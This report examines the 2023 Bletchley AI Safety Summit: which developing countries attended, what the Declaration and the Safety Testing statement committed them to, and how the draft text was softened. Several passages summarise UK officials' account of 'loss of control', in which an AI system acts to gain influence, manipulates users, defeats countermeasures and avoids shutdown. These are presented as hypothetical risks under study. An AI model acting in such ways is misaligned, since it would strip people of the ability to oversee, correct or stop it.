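# Developing countries at the 2023 Bletchley AI Safety Summit: who attended, what they signed and what their ministers said

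## What the summit was for and how Britain described the risk

The AI Safety Summit was an international meeting on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, held on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park in Buckinghamshire, where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. Rishi Sunak's government convened it and billed it as the first global summit on the subject. Governments, AI companies, academics and civil society groups took part, and 28 countries and the European Union agreed a short non-binding text, the Bletchley Declaration. The 28 included India, Brazil, Chile, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Indonesia and the Philippines. Britain had chosen the summit's subject well before ministers from these countries spoke.

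### The meeting and its objectives

Michelle Donelan, then secretary of state for science, innovation and technology, opened the formal preparations in early September 2023. Two representatives of the prime minister, Jonathan Black and Matt Clifford, began talks with other countries and with the leading AI companies. The UK government announced five objectives for the summit, and it set them out again in an introduction to the event, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023):

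- a common understanding of the risks of "frontier AI" and of the need to act on them;
- a way for countries to go on working together on those risks afterwards;
- safety measures for individual organisations to adopt;
- subjects for joint research, such as how to test what a model can do;
- a demonstration that safe development would let AI do good around the world.

Four of the summit's five objectives concern safety, and the last concerns the benefits that would follow from safe development. The announcement also referred to citizens everywhere sharing in the gains, but none of the objectives mentions computing power, money or training for countries that are short of them.

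The UK government published the timetable on 16 October, also under the title *AI Safety Summit* (2023). Day one would consist mostly of roundtables, four on risks and four on what developers, national governments, the international community and scientists should do about them. On day two, Sunak would meet a small group of governments, companies and experts while Donelan met her foreign counterparts to agree next steps.

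### Frontier AI and the three dangers

The British government used "frontier AI" to mean highly capable general-purpose models that matched or exceeded the most advanced models of the day. In late 2023 these were mainly large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard. Large language models are trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word.

*Frontier AI*, a discussion paper the UK government published on 25 October, includes a chart of the summit's scope. The summit covered frontier models and narrow systems with dangerous capabilities, such as AI for bioengineering. It excluded low-risk narrow systems and general models that had fallen behind the frontier. A narrow system that does ordinary harm, such as a lending model that turns down the wrong applicants, is hard to place on this chart.

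In July 2023 Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, dismissed "frontier model" as an "undefinable moving-target term" that let existing models escape regulation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*. Four AI companies had just reserved the term for models that exceed anything in existence. Britain's wording was "match or exceed", which includes the leading products already on sale, so this part of Strait's criticism applies less to the summit. His wider point is stronger, because the chart still put most AI below the frontier out of scope.

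The introduction to the summit singled out two dangers, misuse and loss of control. The timetable listed a roundtable on each, and another on a third danger, unpredictable leaps in capability.

Misuse means using a model for hostile ends, such as designing a pathogen or breaking into a computer network. The discussion paper said that models could already give tailored scientific instructions and troubleshoot some laboratory experiments. It was unclear whether this helped an attacker more than an ordinary web search would, because existing studies had not controlled for that. Officials were more confident that AI would make cyber attacks faster and more numerous, though models' frequent errors still limited their usefulness in 2023. The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, a companion assessment based partly on intelligence, predicted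 that up to 2025 the technology would amplify existing risks more than it would create new ones.

Developers can predict fairly well how much better a model will get at guessing the next word when they add computing power and data, but they can't reliably predict which practical skills it will gain. Users have sometimes discovered skills only after release, so a model could have a dangerous ability before anyone has thought to test for it. Researchers dispute how sudden the known leaps in capability were, a disagreement noted in the discussion paper.

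Loss of control is a situation in which humans can no longer oversee, correct or stop an AI system. The discussion paper describes two ways this could happen. People may hand over more and more decisions because AI systems are cheaper or do the job better, until taking those decisions back is too costly or risky. Or a system may itself act to gain influence and reduce human control. To do this, it would need both a disposition to act that way, which might come from a malicious user's instructions or from goals its developers never intended, and the ability to succeed against people trying to stop it. Officials saw early signs of relevant abilities, such as manipulating users, but judged them insufficient to pose significant risks at the time. They called the catastrophic version "hypothetical and hotly disputed".

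"Catastrophic-risk framing" here means the host's emphasis on mass harm from the misuse of frontier AI, from sudden leaps in its capability or from loss of human control over it. The UK government kept this framing in its statement as chair, which reported that participants had recognised all three dangers as "particularly pressing".

### Sunak's speech and the discussion paper

Sunak (2023) made the case for this emphasis in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, given on 26 October at the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences. He focused on the dangers, though he said it would have been easier to talk about the opportunities. He warned that AI could help with chemical or biological weapons, terrorism, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and that "in the most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity could lose control of it completely. He then read out a statement that hundreds of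 AI experts had made earlier that year, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority.

Sunak immediately added that people did not need to lose sleep over this risk now, that he did not want to be alarmist, and that some experts thought it would never happen.

He had several reasons for raising it anyway. The consequences would be extremely serious if these risks materialised, and many of the biggest AI developers were themselves warning of them. Those developers were also the only people testing their models for safety, while competing to build the best ones fastest, and Sunak did not think they should be left to judge their own work. He argued that only governments could properly assess risks to national security, and that countries needed a shared understanding of the risks to deal with them together.

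This argument rests on the size of the stakes, and it works even for someone who thinks extinction very improbable. But it can't settle how much attention a remote catastrophe should get compared with harm that is already happening, and critics pressed Sunak on that point. Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* reported experts' complaint that the government still focused too much on speculative catastrophe and too little on the damage AI was already doing.

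Despite the talk of extinction, the measures in the speech were fairly modest. Sunak rejected any rush to regulate, arguing that nobody can write sensible laws for something they do not yet fully understand. He announced an AI Safety Institute, a public body to test new models for risks ranging from bias to the most extreme. It is now called the AI Security Institute and is still part of the science ministry. He also proposed an international expert panel, modelled on the UN's climate science panel, with members nominated by the countries and organisations at the summit.

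Sunak offered the institute's work to the rest of the world. Britain was also spending almost £1 billion on a supercomputer, but he presented that as a reason for entrepreneurs to choose the UK. He mentioned world hunger and crop failure among the problems AI might help solve, but did not mention developing countries.

The papers that accompanied the speech are more guarded than the speech. The main discussion paper, written by officials, does not represent government policy, and commenting on it did not mean that outside experts endorsed it. It mainly argues that governments needed more research into the risks because progress had been fast, would probably continue for several years and might bring surprises. It also reports that many, if not most, researchers did not expect AI to match human performance generally within twenty years.

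*Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, written by the UK's Government Office for Science before the summit opened, concluded that there was not enough evidence to rule out an existential threat from future AI systems, but that many experts thought one highly unlikely. To pose such a threat, a system would have to gain control over something like weapons or financial infrastructure, defeat the measures taken against it and avoid being switched off. The paper also noted that many of the people predicting human-level AI soon had a commercial interest in it. Like the summit's critics, it warned against concentrating on unpredictable future risks at the expense of clear near-term ones, which it said "would be inefficient".

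### The session on society

The speech alone gives a misleading picture of the agenda. A fourth roundtable on risks covered the spread of frontier AI through society, and its listed topics were election disruption, bias, crime, online safety and the worsening of global inequalities. Ministers who raised inequality at Bletchley were therefore addressing a topic already on the British programme. They could depart from the British framing only in how much weight they gave inequality or in what they wanted done about it.

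The discussion paper, unlike the timetable, covers societal harms before misuse and loss of control. Several passages on societal harms are relevant to poorer countries, though officials did not write them with those countries particularly in mind. Training data reflects the cultures with the most internet access and underrepresents some languages and world views. Developing a leading model already cost tens of millions of pounds and could come to cost hundreds of millions or even billions, which keeps smaller players out of the market.

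*AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the UK government's account of the first day, describes wide-ranging discussions. The summary of the society roundtable, chaired by Marietje Schaake of Stanford University, uses "existential threat" to refer to what known frontier AI could do to democracy, human rights and equality. According to the summary of the discussion on loss of control, chaired by Singapore's minister Josephine Teo, current models posed no existential risk. The roundtable on international action listed sharing the benefits of AI in ways that narrow global inequalities among its priorities for the next twelve months. The summaries name the chairs but do not attribute any point to a speaker, so they are not evidence of what a particular government said.

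Only one of the four roundtables on risks dealt with society. The introduction to the summit gives the official reason. Britain considered misinformation, bias and job losses important, but thought existing international processes and national governments could handle them best, and it did not want to duplicate their work. Donelan said in a podcast interview that nobody had yet done in-depth work "solely on the Frontier". AlgorithmWatch's *AI Safety Summit*, a commentary that quotes her, argues that plenty of well-funded organisations, often with links to technology companies, were already doing that work.

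The official answer has a further weakness from the standpoint of developing countries. The introduction points to work at the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI, the Council of Europe and the G7's Hiroshima process, but in 2023 five of the eight governments (Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Indonesia and the Philippines) belonged to none of these bodies. Chile belonged only to the OECD, and India and Brazil only to the Global Partnership. All eight belonged to UNESCO, whose member states had adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021, but the introduction does not name it. The list was not meant to be complete, but a minister from Kenya or Indonesia could easily take "other forums" to mean bodies in which their government had no seat.

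### "Developing countries", "Global South" and the eight governments

The two usual labels for these countries have no fixed meaning. "Developing country" can refer to income, but at the World Trade Organization it is a status that members claim for themselves. "Global South" is a loose political label for developing countries and only roughly geographic, since India, Nigeria and the Philippines lie entirely north of the equator.

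Developing countries are hard to define by income. Chile belongs to the OECD, whose members are mostly rich, and the World Bank classes it as high-income, but it also belongs to the Group of 77, the developing countries' bloc at the United Nations. So do Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which are both rich. China calls itself a developing country and often speaks for the global South, but Sunak justified inviting it to Bletchley by counting it among the world's leading AI powers.

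This report follows eight governments by name, so it doesn't have to settle any of this. All eight appear in the Declaration and belong to the Group of 77. None was home to the companies that the Government Office for Science expected to lead in the near future, which included OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. The eight would mainly use, buy and regulate frontier AI models built by others. China and the Gulf states were in a different position, because China had substantial AI developers of its own and the Gulf states had the money to enter the field. Singapore, another rich member of the bloc, had a minister chairing the discussion of one of the host's central topics.

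Chile is the borderline case. Its position relative to the big AI developers is much like Brazil's, and without it Brazil would be the only Latin American country in the group. The other seven countries fell into three World Bank income groups in 2023. Rwanda was low-income; India, Kenya, Nigeria and the Philippines were lower-middle-income; and Brazil and Indonesia were upper-middle-income. Because the countries differ so much, a statement by one of the eight ministers is evidence about that minister's government and can't be taken as the view of the Global South.

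## Who was invited and who came

Britain had no standing membership to invite when it drew up the guest list. AI summits are a new kind of meeting with few formal rules, as Data Privacy Brasil's *Briefing sobre a Cúpula de Impacto de IA de 2026* (2026) explains, and the host government can largely organise one as it likes. Eight developing countries of very different sizes came to Bletchley, and most others did not, because of whom Britain invited and who accepted.

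### The cap of 100

The UK government planned for "around 100 participants" and said that a small meeting would keep the discussion focused. Matt Clifford, one of the prime minister's two representatives, added on X that Bletchley Park is a small venue, as UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* reported. He expected to divide the places roughly between cabinet ministers, heads of AI companies, academics and civil society. The only companies he wanted there were those "building the most powerful models", so that the other attendees could scrutinise them.

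Attendance exceeded the cap. On 31 October, the day before the opening, the UK government published a list of confirmed attendees that named 27 foreign governments, 46 academic and civil society bodies, 40 companies and related organisations, and seven multilateral organisations. Even one delegate from each of these 120 entries would have exceeded the limit. In a Washington talk on 13 November, transcribed in the Brookings Institution's *AI Safety Beyond the UK Summit* (2023), the science secretary, Michelle Donelan, said more than 150 representatives had attended.

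The list names no individuals, and the UK government described it in two different ways. Later in November, an MP asked for the invitation and attendance lists, and Saqib Bhatti, a junior minister, pointed to the published list of organisations "which attended". In January 2024 Andrew Western, a Labour MP, asked for the names of the people who had come. Bhatti then described the same list as a list of those who had confirmed before the summit. He promised a more detailed one "in due course", once officials had dealt with data protection rules.

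The January description is the accurate one, because at least one government on the list did not attend. Bhatti did not provide the invitation list in either answer. Without it, outsiders can't tell whether an absent government declined an invitation or never received one.

### How Britain chose the countries

Officials used several phrases for the governments they wanted to attend. In a July 2023 parliamentary answer, reproduced in StreetGuide's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a minister promised a summit with "key countries". According to an announcement published by Bletchley Park on 24 August, Clifford and his colleague Jonathan Black were rallying "leading AI nations". By early September officials were again referring to "key countries", some of which had already been invited, according to *Government reveals AI Safety Summit Ambitions*, a notice from the British technology trade body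 techUK.

The UK government came closest to giving a criterion for invitations in its official introduction to the summit, where it said it would bring together a small number of countries and other participants "who have already done thinking in this area". In PoliticsHome's *Britain can become a leader in AI safety*, Clifford argued instead that because AI does not stop at borders, the conversation had to be global and include some countries with which Britain had deep differences.

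Britain does not appear to have published any rule for applying these phrases, and no single phrase explains the whole list. "Leading AI nations" is a poor description of Kenya or Rwanda in 2023. The phrase about prior thinking fits some of the eight better. The British embassy in Manila's *PH AI Leaders engage in roundtable with UK Ambassador* describes the Philippines as one of the first 50 countries to have a national AI strategy, and Rwanda had adopted a national AI policy in April 2023.

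Nigeria and Kenya had no such strategy yet, according to *Nigeria, Kenya and Rwanda to ensure AI safety with ‘The Bletchley Declaration’*, an article on the African technology news site Condia. Condia also reports that all three African participants ranked among the continent's ten governments most ready for AI. The other seven were not at Bletchley, so readiness can't have been the only criterion either.

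All three also belong to the Commonwealth. *UK unites with global partners to accelerate development using AI* (2023), a UK government press release on an £80 million aid collaboration that Britain announced on the summit's first day, quotes ministers from each of them. This pattern suggests that existing ties with Britain may have helped them onto the list, though officials did not give that as a reason.

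### Who led the eight delegations

Since Britain named no delegates, the names have to come from elsewhere, and the evidence varies a good deal in quality.

Among African countries, attendance is clearest for Nigeria and Rwanda. A photograph in Condia's article shows Nigeria's Bosun Tijani and Rwanda's Paula Ingabire at the summit, and the article quotes from a speech Tijani gave there. Toyosi Akerele-Ogunsiji, who attended as founder of the Lagos organisation Rise Networks, also reports remarks by Tijani and includes a captioned picture of Ingabire in her illustrated notes, *Of Guardrails, Sandboxes & Human Centred Artificial Intelligence*.

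Evidence that the Philippines took part comes from before and after the summit. Two weeks beforehand, the British embassy announced that the Department of Information and Communications Technology would represent the country, and Jocelle Batapa-Sigue, a department official, spoke at the embassy of Secretary Ivan John Uy's participation. Akerele-Ogunsiji reports what Uy said. Batapa-Sigue later confirmed that the country had taken part, on a page about the following summit (Batapa-Sigue (2024), in *DICT Philippines Participates in AI Seoul Summit*).

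It is harder to establish who attended for Kenya. Akerele-Ogunsiji's notes contain photographs of Philip Thigo, but she does not say where they were taken. If he was at the summit, he could have been there for Kenya or for the UN. The Star's *Public policy expert Philip Thigo appointed to UN advisory body on AI* (2023), published five days before the summit, describes him as both an adviser to the Kenyan government on open government and a new member of the UN body. Her captions identify him by the UN post. Eliud Owalo, Kenya's cabinet secretary for information and communications, is quoted in the British press release on aid, but he could have approved the quotation from Nairobi, so it does not show that he attended.

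| Government | Head of delegation | Rank | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Rajeev Chandrasekhar | Minister of state for electronics and IT, below cabinet rank | His own statements at the summit |
| Brazil | Name not established | Not established | The British list and the Declaration name only the country |
| Chile | Name not established | Not established | The Declaration names only the country |
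| Kenya | Not established; Philip Thigo probably present | Thigo was a government adviser | Akerele-Ogunsiji; The Star |
| Nigeria | Bosun Tijani | Minister of communications, innovation and digital economy | Condia; Akerele-Ogunsiji |
| Rwanda | Paula Ingabire | Minister of ICT and innovation | Condia; Akerele-Ogunsiji |
| Indonesia | Name not established | Not established | The British list and the Declaration name only the country |
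| Philippines | Ivan John Uy | Secretary of information and communications technology, a cabinet post | UK government; Akerele-Ogunsiji |

The missing information on Brazil, Indonesia and Chile doesn't show that these governments sent junior officials or that their delegates kept quiet. A Brazilian or Indonesian ministry may well have announced a delegate's name that the UK government never published.

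### Chile and New Zealand

The British list of 31 October includes New Zealand but not Chile. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) includes Chile but not New Zealand among the countries represented, and a note at the end records that New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024. Both documents come to 28 countries when Britain is added to the first, so the official total doesn't show which countries attended.

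New Zealand confirmed that it would attend but did not come. RNZ's *New Zealand representatives to join world-first global AI summit* (2023) reported that, three days before the opening, officials still expected to attend but were discussing with Britain what level of representation was appropriate under a caretaker government. On 3 November, RNZ's *A.I safety commitment signed by 29 countries, NZ not present at summit* (2023) explained that New Zealand had not signed because nobody had represented it at the summit. A few days later, Baulis (2023), in *Prizewinning Birds Vs. AI*, complained that the country hadn't turned up and suggested blaming the caretaker government. New Zealand signed up a year later under a new government.

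*Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, KOMORI Takuo's Participation* (2023), published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and dated 7 November, seems to contradict this. It still lists New Zealand among the main participants and leaves out Chile. But the ministry almost certainly copied the British list. Its version puts Saudi Arabia between Kenya and the Netherlands, and Korea between Nigeria and the Philippines. That order is alphabetical only under the names Britain had used, "Kingdom of Saudi Arabia" and "Republic of Korea". The ministry's page is therefore not independent evidence that Chile was absent.

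A Chilean delegate probably attended. Britain put Chile in the main list of "countries represented" but gave New Zealand, which had not attended, a separate dated note when it joined. RNZ's explanation also implies that a government had to be present to sign in November 2023. Chile is missing from the list of 31 October, and the simplest reading is that it confirmed too late to be included.

This still rests on one government's statement, which doesn't name a representative. A minister, a civil servant or a diplomat from the embassy in London would each have counted as representation, and the Declaration does not distinguish between them. Chile's science minister had led negotiations on AI ethics among Latin American and Caribbean governments the week before, but that doesn't show that she attended the summit.

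### Absent countries

Three of Africa's 54 governments came to Bletchley, as did two of the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean. Twenty governments from that region signed the Santiago meeting's declaration on ethical AI, according to Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Chile liderará iniciativa de gobernanza de Inteligencia Artificial en América Latina* (2023). Eighteen of them, including Mexico, Argentina, Colombia and Peru, were not at Bletchley. Many governments in the region were interested in AI policy, though a regional meeting on ethics is easier to fill than a small one on frontier risk.

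South Africa was the most conspicuous African absentee because it is the only African country in the G20. Of the G20's 19 countries, the only others missing were Mexico, Argentina and Russia. Egypt, Ethiopia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo were also absent, as were Pakistan, Bangladesh and Vietnam. Each of these six countries has a population of roughly 100 million or more. Rwanda was the only low-income country that attended, and no small island state from the Caribbean or the Pacific took part.

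Developing countries were better represented by population than by number of governments. The eight governments represented well over two billion people, though about three in five of them were Indian. Britain had invited several of the largest developing countries and a few smaller ones, so a range of regions was represented but most poor countries were not. Some of the missing countries joined soon afterwards. Batapa-Sigue's account of the follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024 lists Mexico among the countries represented by ministers.

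### Companies, universities and civil society

Developing countries had even less of a presence outside the government delegations. The 86 companies, universities and civil society groups on the British list include just three based in developing countries other than China, Singapore and the Gulf states:

- Rise Networks, from Lagos, which works on data and AI for development;
- the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, an African Union body based in the Gambia;
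- the National University of Córdoba, in Argentina.

The list puts the African Commission under "academia and civil society", although governments set it up by treaty. Argentina had a university at the summit, Córdoba, but no government delegation. Of the 86, only Rise Networks was based in one of the eight countries. India sent a minister, but no Indian company or university appears on the list, despite the country's large software industry.

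Chinese participants included Alibaba, Tencent, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Concordia AI, a Beijing group working on AI safety. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute and the National University of Singapore also attended. Half of the 40 companies and related organisations at the summit had their headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees*.

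Clifford's rule about the most powerful models partly explains this, because hardly any such models came from developing countries. But the organisers did not apply the rule strictly. They also included techUK, the investment group Omidyar and the defence company Helsing, and Rise Networks itself was listed under industry. They could have made more exceptions for organisations from poorer countries.

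Akerele-Ogunsiji saw the British invitation as recognition that countries like Nigeria had perspectives worth including. She said she spoke in the roundtable on society, where she argued that countries with less data and technical capacity were more exposed to misuse of frontier AI. In the session on national policymakers, she said it was dangerous to exclude most of a technology's beneficiaries from shaping it.

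Counting organisations by their headquarters may well miss delegates from developing countries who represent Western universities. The list may also be incomplete. Akerele-Ogunsiji's notes include a photograph of Karim Beguir, head of InstaDeep, an AI company that began in Tunisia and moved to London. InstaDeep is not on the list. Beguir may have come late or under another name, or the photograph may have been taken elsewhere.

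### Complaints before the summit

Much of the argument about the guest list before the opening was domestic. Alex Davies-Jones, Labour's technology spokesperson, accused the government of keeping her party "in the dark" about its plans, according to PoliticsHome's *Labour "Left In The Dark" On Global AI Safety Summit*. Some Conservatives objected to China's attendance. Two days before the opening, more than 100 trade unions, civil society groups and individuals published an open letter to Sunak calling the summit a missed opportunity. They complained that it marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI while large technology companies had privileged access.

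None of the three objections was specifically about how few developing countries were invited. The open letter comes closest to a complaint about poorer countries, because many of the people it was about live outside Britain. Others may have raised the issue before the summit, and governments that weren't invited may have been unhappy about it.

The organisers answered that attendance had to be limited, so they had consulted more widely before the summit. The UK government counted 24 events in its summary of this work and still described the summit's guests as "globally representative". But it said the partnerships behind these events were meant to hear the widest range of domestic voices, and the partners were British institutions such as the Royal Society, the British Academy and the Alan Turing Institute. This was a reasonable answer to a British charity without an invitation, but a much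 weaker one to a university in Dhaka or a trade union in Bogotá. Organisations like these could put questions to Clifford and Donelan in online sessions open to anyone in the world.

The Philippines already had a place at the summit when an embassy roundtable in Manila brought together Philippine officials, academics and businesses on 17 October. In an AFP video carried by The Manila Times as *UK foreign secretary applauds diversity at global AI Summit*, the foreign secretary, James Cleverly, said he was proud that people from the developing world were taking part.

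## What the governments agreed to, and the agreement they were not part of

The eight governments joined two of the summit's three main agreements: the Bletchley Declaration of 1 November 2023 and the decision, a day later, to support an expert report on the risks of frontier AI. They were not part of the third, the Safety Testing statement of 2 November, in which ten other countries, the European Union and ten companies or company divisions agreed to work together on testing new models.

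### The sentence on catastrophic harm

The Declaration discusses the benefits of AI and general risks such as bias before turning to frontier AI. In the fourth paragraph, the governments state that the most significant capabilities of frontier models have "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm", intentional or not.

This is a fairly weak claim, which a government could accept even if it thought a catastrophe very unlikely. The governments agreed that catastrophic harm was possible but gave no probability or date. They also left out extinction, although Sunak had read out the experts' warning about it six days earlier.

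Still, that paragraph covers all three of the host's dangers. It names misuse, and it describes loss of control as "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", where alignment means that a system does what people want it to do. It addresses unpredictable leaps in capability only briefly, noting that frontier capabilities are poorly understood and therefore hard to predict. The governments added that they were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and the spread of disinformation. All eight accepted this wording, and the published text records no reservation by any of them.

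The Declaration covers present-day harms more fully than the summit's objectives did. The governments listed human rights, fairness, bias and privacy among the issues they called "critically important", and they affirmed the urgency of addressing them. They gave frontier risks slightly higher priority, calling it "especially urgent" to understand those risks and the possible responses. A minister concerned about biased hiring software could therefore cite agreed language, as could one worried about engineered pathogens.

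### Limits on action

The Declaration let each government decide how far to act. On frontier risks, the governments resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act", and the phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" occur five times in the text. The governments also recognised that their policies might differ with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". That wording suited Britain, which did not want to legislate quickly, and the EU, which was negotiating its AI Act. It also let Kenya or Indonesia agree to the Declaration without copying anyone's rules.

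The Lowy Institute's commentary *The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit* calls the Declaration a "jumbled collection of commonplace platitudes". It finds only one commitment in the text, a promise to work together, and says this mostly refers back to existing international initiatives. It considers the Declaration no advance on UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI, which far more countries supported.

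The Lowy Institute's criticism is a little too harsh. The governments resolved to work together on AI in general, intensify their cooperation on frontier risks, support an international network of research on frontier safety, and keep up a global dialogue. Some of this had results almost immediately, since South Korea and France agreed to host the next summits and the participating countries backed the expert report. But none of these resolutions commits a government to a particular policy, so the Lowy Institute is right about the lack of substance.

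### The clauses on development

The Declaration uses the term "developing countries" in only one sentence. It mentions the digital divide between people who have internet access, devices and digital skills and people who do not. It also mentions the "development gap" between richer and poorer countries, and capacity building, which means help with the skills, institutions, data and computing power a country needs to use and govern AI.

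The verbs in this sentence are weak. The governments *note* the importance of inclusive AI and of bridging the digital divide. They *reaffirm* that international collaboration should "endeavour" to involve a broad range of partners, again "as appropriate". They *welcome* policies that "could help" developing countries build capacity and use AI for sustainable growth.

It's hard to see how a government could break this clause. It includes no sum of money, deadline or duty to report on progress, and it doesn't assign the work to any country or institution. A government can welcome a helpful policy without having one, so rich countries could have done nothing for poorer ones after Bletchley and still have complied.

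The reference to the Sustainable Development Goals has the same weakness, because it sets a shared aim without giving any country a task. UN members adopted these 17 goals, on subjects such as poverty, health and education, in 2015 and aim to meet them by 2030. In the Declaration, the governments affirm the need to use AI "for good and for all", including in food security, public services and climate, to strengthen efforts towards the goals.

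Most of the clauses on frontier AI would fail this test too, so the loose wording doesn't show that the drafters treated developing countries worse than other subjects. But the Declaration sets an agenda for further work on frontier risk, and the summit produced a report and a testing agreement on it. The Declaration contains no equivalent agenda for capacity building. Britain and its partners announced their £80 million AI programme for Africa separately, and the Declaration doesn't mention it.

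The sentence may still have been useful to developing countries, whose governments could quote it when they later asked for help. It showed that the United States, China and the EU had all accepted, in a text about AI safety, that capacity in developing countries mattered. The Declaration never mentions computing power, so a government asking for that would have had less to quote.

According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), participants discussed how developing countries may have little access to the "technology stack" needed to design AI (the chips, data and software it is built from) but will still feel its effects. Some participants ranked access to data and computing power among the most critical conditions for AI safety. This is more specific than anything in the Declaration, but the summary doesn't name those participants.

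### What "signing" meant

British officials variously described the governments as agreeing to, endorsing and signing the Declaration. In the UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), a press release from the first day, countries "agreed" to the Declaration and were "endorsing" it, while Donelan called it "signed". In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) said that every nation represented had signed it. A week later, the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), a written statement to MPs, counted 28 governments as signatories.

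The Declaration is a political statement. The text published by the UK government has no signatures and ends with a list introduced by the words "The countries represented were". It has none of the provisions on ratification or entry into force that a treaty would normally have. "Signing" it most likely meant that a government allowed Britain to put its name on the list. A government that later ignored the text would risk some embarrassment but no legal penalty.

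For the same reason, the Declaration is poor evidence of what any one minister thought. Brazil's entry shows that the Brazilian government accepted the text, but not who accepted it, at what rank, or whether officials in Brasília had argued over the wording. The press release of 1 November names Brazil, India, Kenya and Nigeria among the endorsing countries but quotes no one from the eight governments. The only foreign governments it quotes are those of France and South Korea, the hosts of the next summits.

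### How the text changed

The Declaration existed in draft at least two weeks before the summit. In *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*, Milligan and Deutsch (2023) described a version dated 16 October that Britain had circulated to attendees. Officials wanted to settle the final wording by 25 October. Some of the phrases Milligan and Deutsch quoted from the draft can be compared with the published text.

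| Subject | Draft of 16 October | Published text |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | "significant, even catastrophic, harm" from the "most dangerous capabilities" | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the "most significant capabilities" |
| Misuse and control | The "most significant" of the risks at the frontier | "Substantial risks may arise" |
| Loss of control | Systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
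| Powerful models | "potentially dangerous" | "potentially harmful" |
| Testing | "clear evaluation metrics" | "appropriate evaluation metrics" |

The drafters kept "catastrophic" but softened much of the wording around it. The biggest change was to the passage on loss of control. The draft described an AI system that might try to gain power, while the published text refers only to unintended problems. The drafters also removed the word "dangerous" from the Declaration, though the British press release still calls frontier capabilities "potentially dangerous".

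It isn't clear who asked for these changes. Milligan and Deutsch reported only what the European Commission wanted, which was a process for international cooperation on frontier safety and an approach that fitted the EU's own AI legislation. There seems to be no public record of what any of the eight governments requested, or of who proposed the sentence on developing countries. One of the eight could have asked for it, or Britain could equally have written it to attract wider support. Their article doesn't mention such a sentence in the draft, but it quoted only parts of the document.

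Governments agreed on the Declaration before the summit, so any that wanted changes had to ask for them beforehand. The Independent's *‘World-first’ Bletchley declaration on AI safety agreed ahead of summit* (2023) appeared late in the morning of the first day, when the discussions had barely begun. Ministers could not have altered the text in the roundtables, so a speech at Bletchley that was more critical than the Declaration doesn't mean the minister's government had lost an argument over the drafting.

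### The Safety Testing statement

On the second day, a smaller group of governments reached a more practical agreement. Its text, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), lists Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, the United States and the EU. The industry participants were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. None of the eight governments is on the list, and neither is China.

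Sunak had objected before the summit to companies judging their own work. The governments in the smaller group now planned to:

- see that outsiders also test the frontier models developed in their countries, before and after release, for risks to national security, public safety and society;
- invest in their own ability to run such tests, "depending on their circumstances";
- share the results with other countries where a model will be in use, if they can do so safely;
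- exchange staff, work towards common testing methods and develop shared standards "in due course".

The statement gives developers responsibility for devising and carrying out safety tests, but includes no promise to let governments examine their models. That promise is in the Chair's Summary, which reports that the companies agreed to support independent testing of the next versions of their models. The UK government also welcomed their commitments to let its new AI Safety Institute test models before release.

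Perrigo (2023), in *Inside the U.K.’s AI Safety Summit*, found that the announcement on early access gave little detail. The statement doesn't specify any tests or the results a model must achieve on them, and it gives no government the power to stop a release. Like the Declaration, it relies on voluntary cooperation.

The agreement mentions developing countries only at the end, where the participants would, "as appropriate, look to support" safety testing capabilities with partners in those countries. This is narrower than the Declaration's sentence on capacity building and just as heavily hedged, but it names a particular skill that richer governments might help with. Britain separately undertook, through its institute, to help other countries develop their own testing.

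### How Britain chose the smaller group

Sunak called the participants "like-minded governments". His deputy, Oliver Dowden, had already said that it might not be appropriate for China to join some sessions in which "like-minded" countries were working together, according to Fortune (2023).

*Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), a commentary from the University of Southampton, reports that Chinese vice-minister Wu Zhaohui attended the closed government leaders' meetings that day, though nobody publicly acknowledged his attendance at the time. So the names on the testing statement may not match who attended the closed sessions, and one of the eight could conceivably have had someone there too.

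The timetable may be a more ordinary explanation for the eight governments' absence. It scheduled separate meetings for Sunak and Donelan on the second day, and ministers from the eight were probably in Donelan's. The Chair's Summary is consistent with this division, since it credits "digital ministers" with committing to the expert report. It isn't known whether Britain offered any of the eight a place in the testing group, or whether any of them wanted one.

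### The Carnegie claim

Cuéllar (2023) contradicts all this in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*. He wrote that 28 governments and the leading AI companies had jointly committed to safety tests before release, and that China, Brazil, India and Indonesia were among the countries that signed. Cuéllar was then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. Its staff had helped Britain prepare parts of the summit, and it had a seat in the final closed session.

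He was wrong about who joined. The testing statement's list of participants does not include Brazil, India, Indonesia or China, and the Lowy Institute's commentary gives the same short list. The Chair's Summary attributes the Declaration to the "countries attending" but the testing agreement only to "a number of countries".

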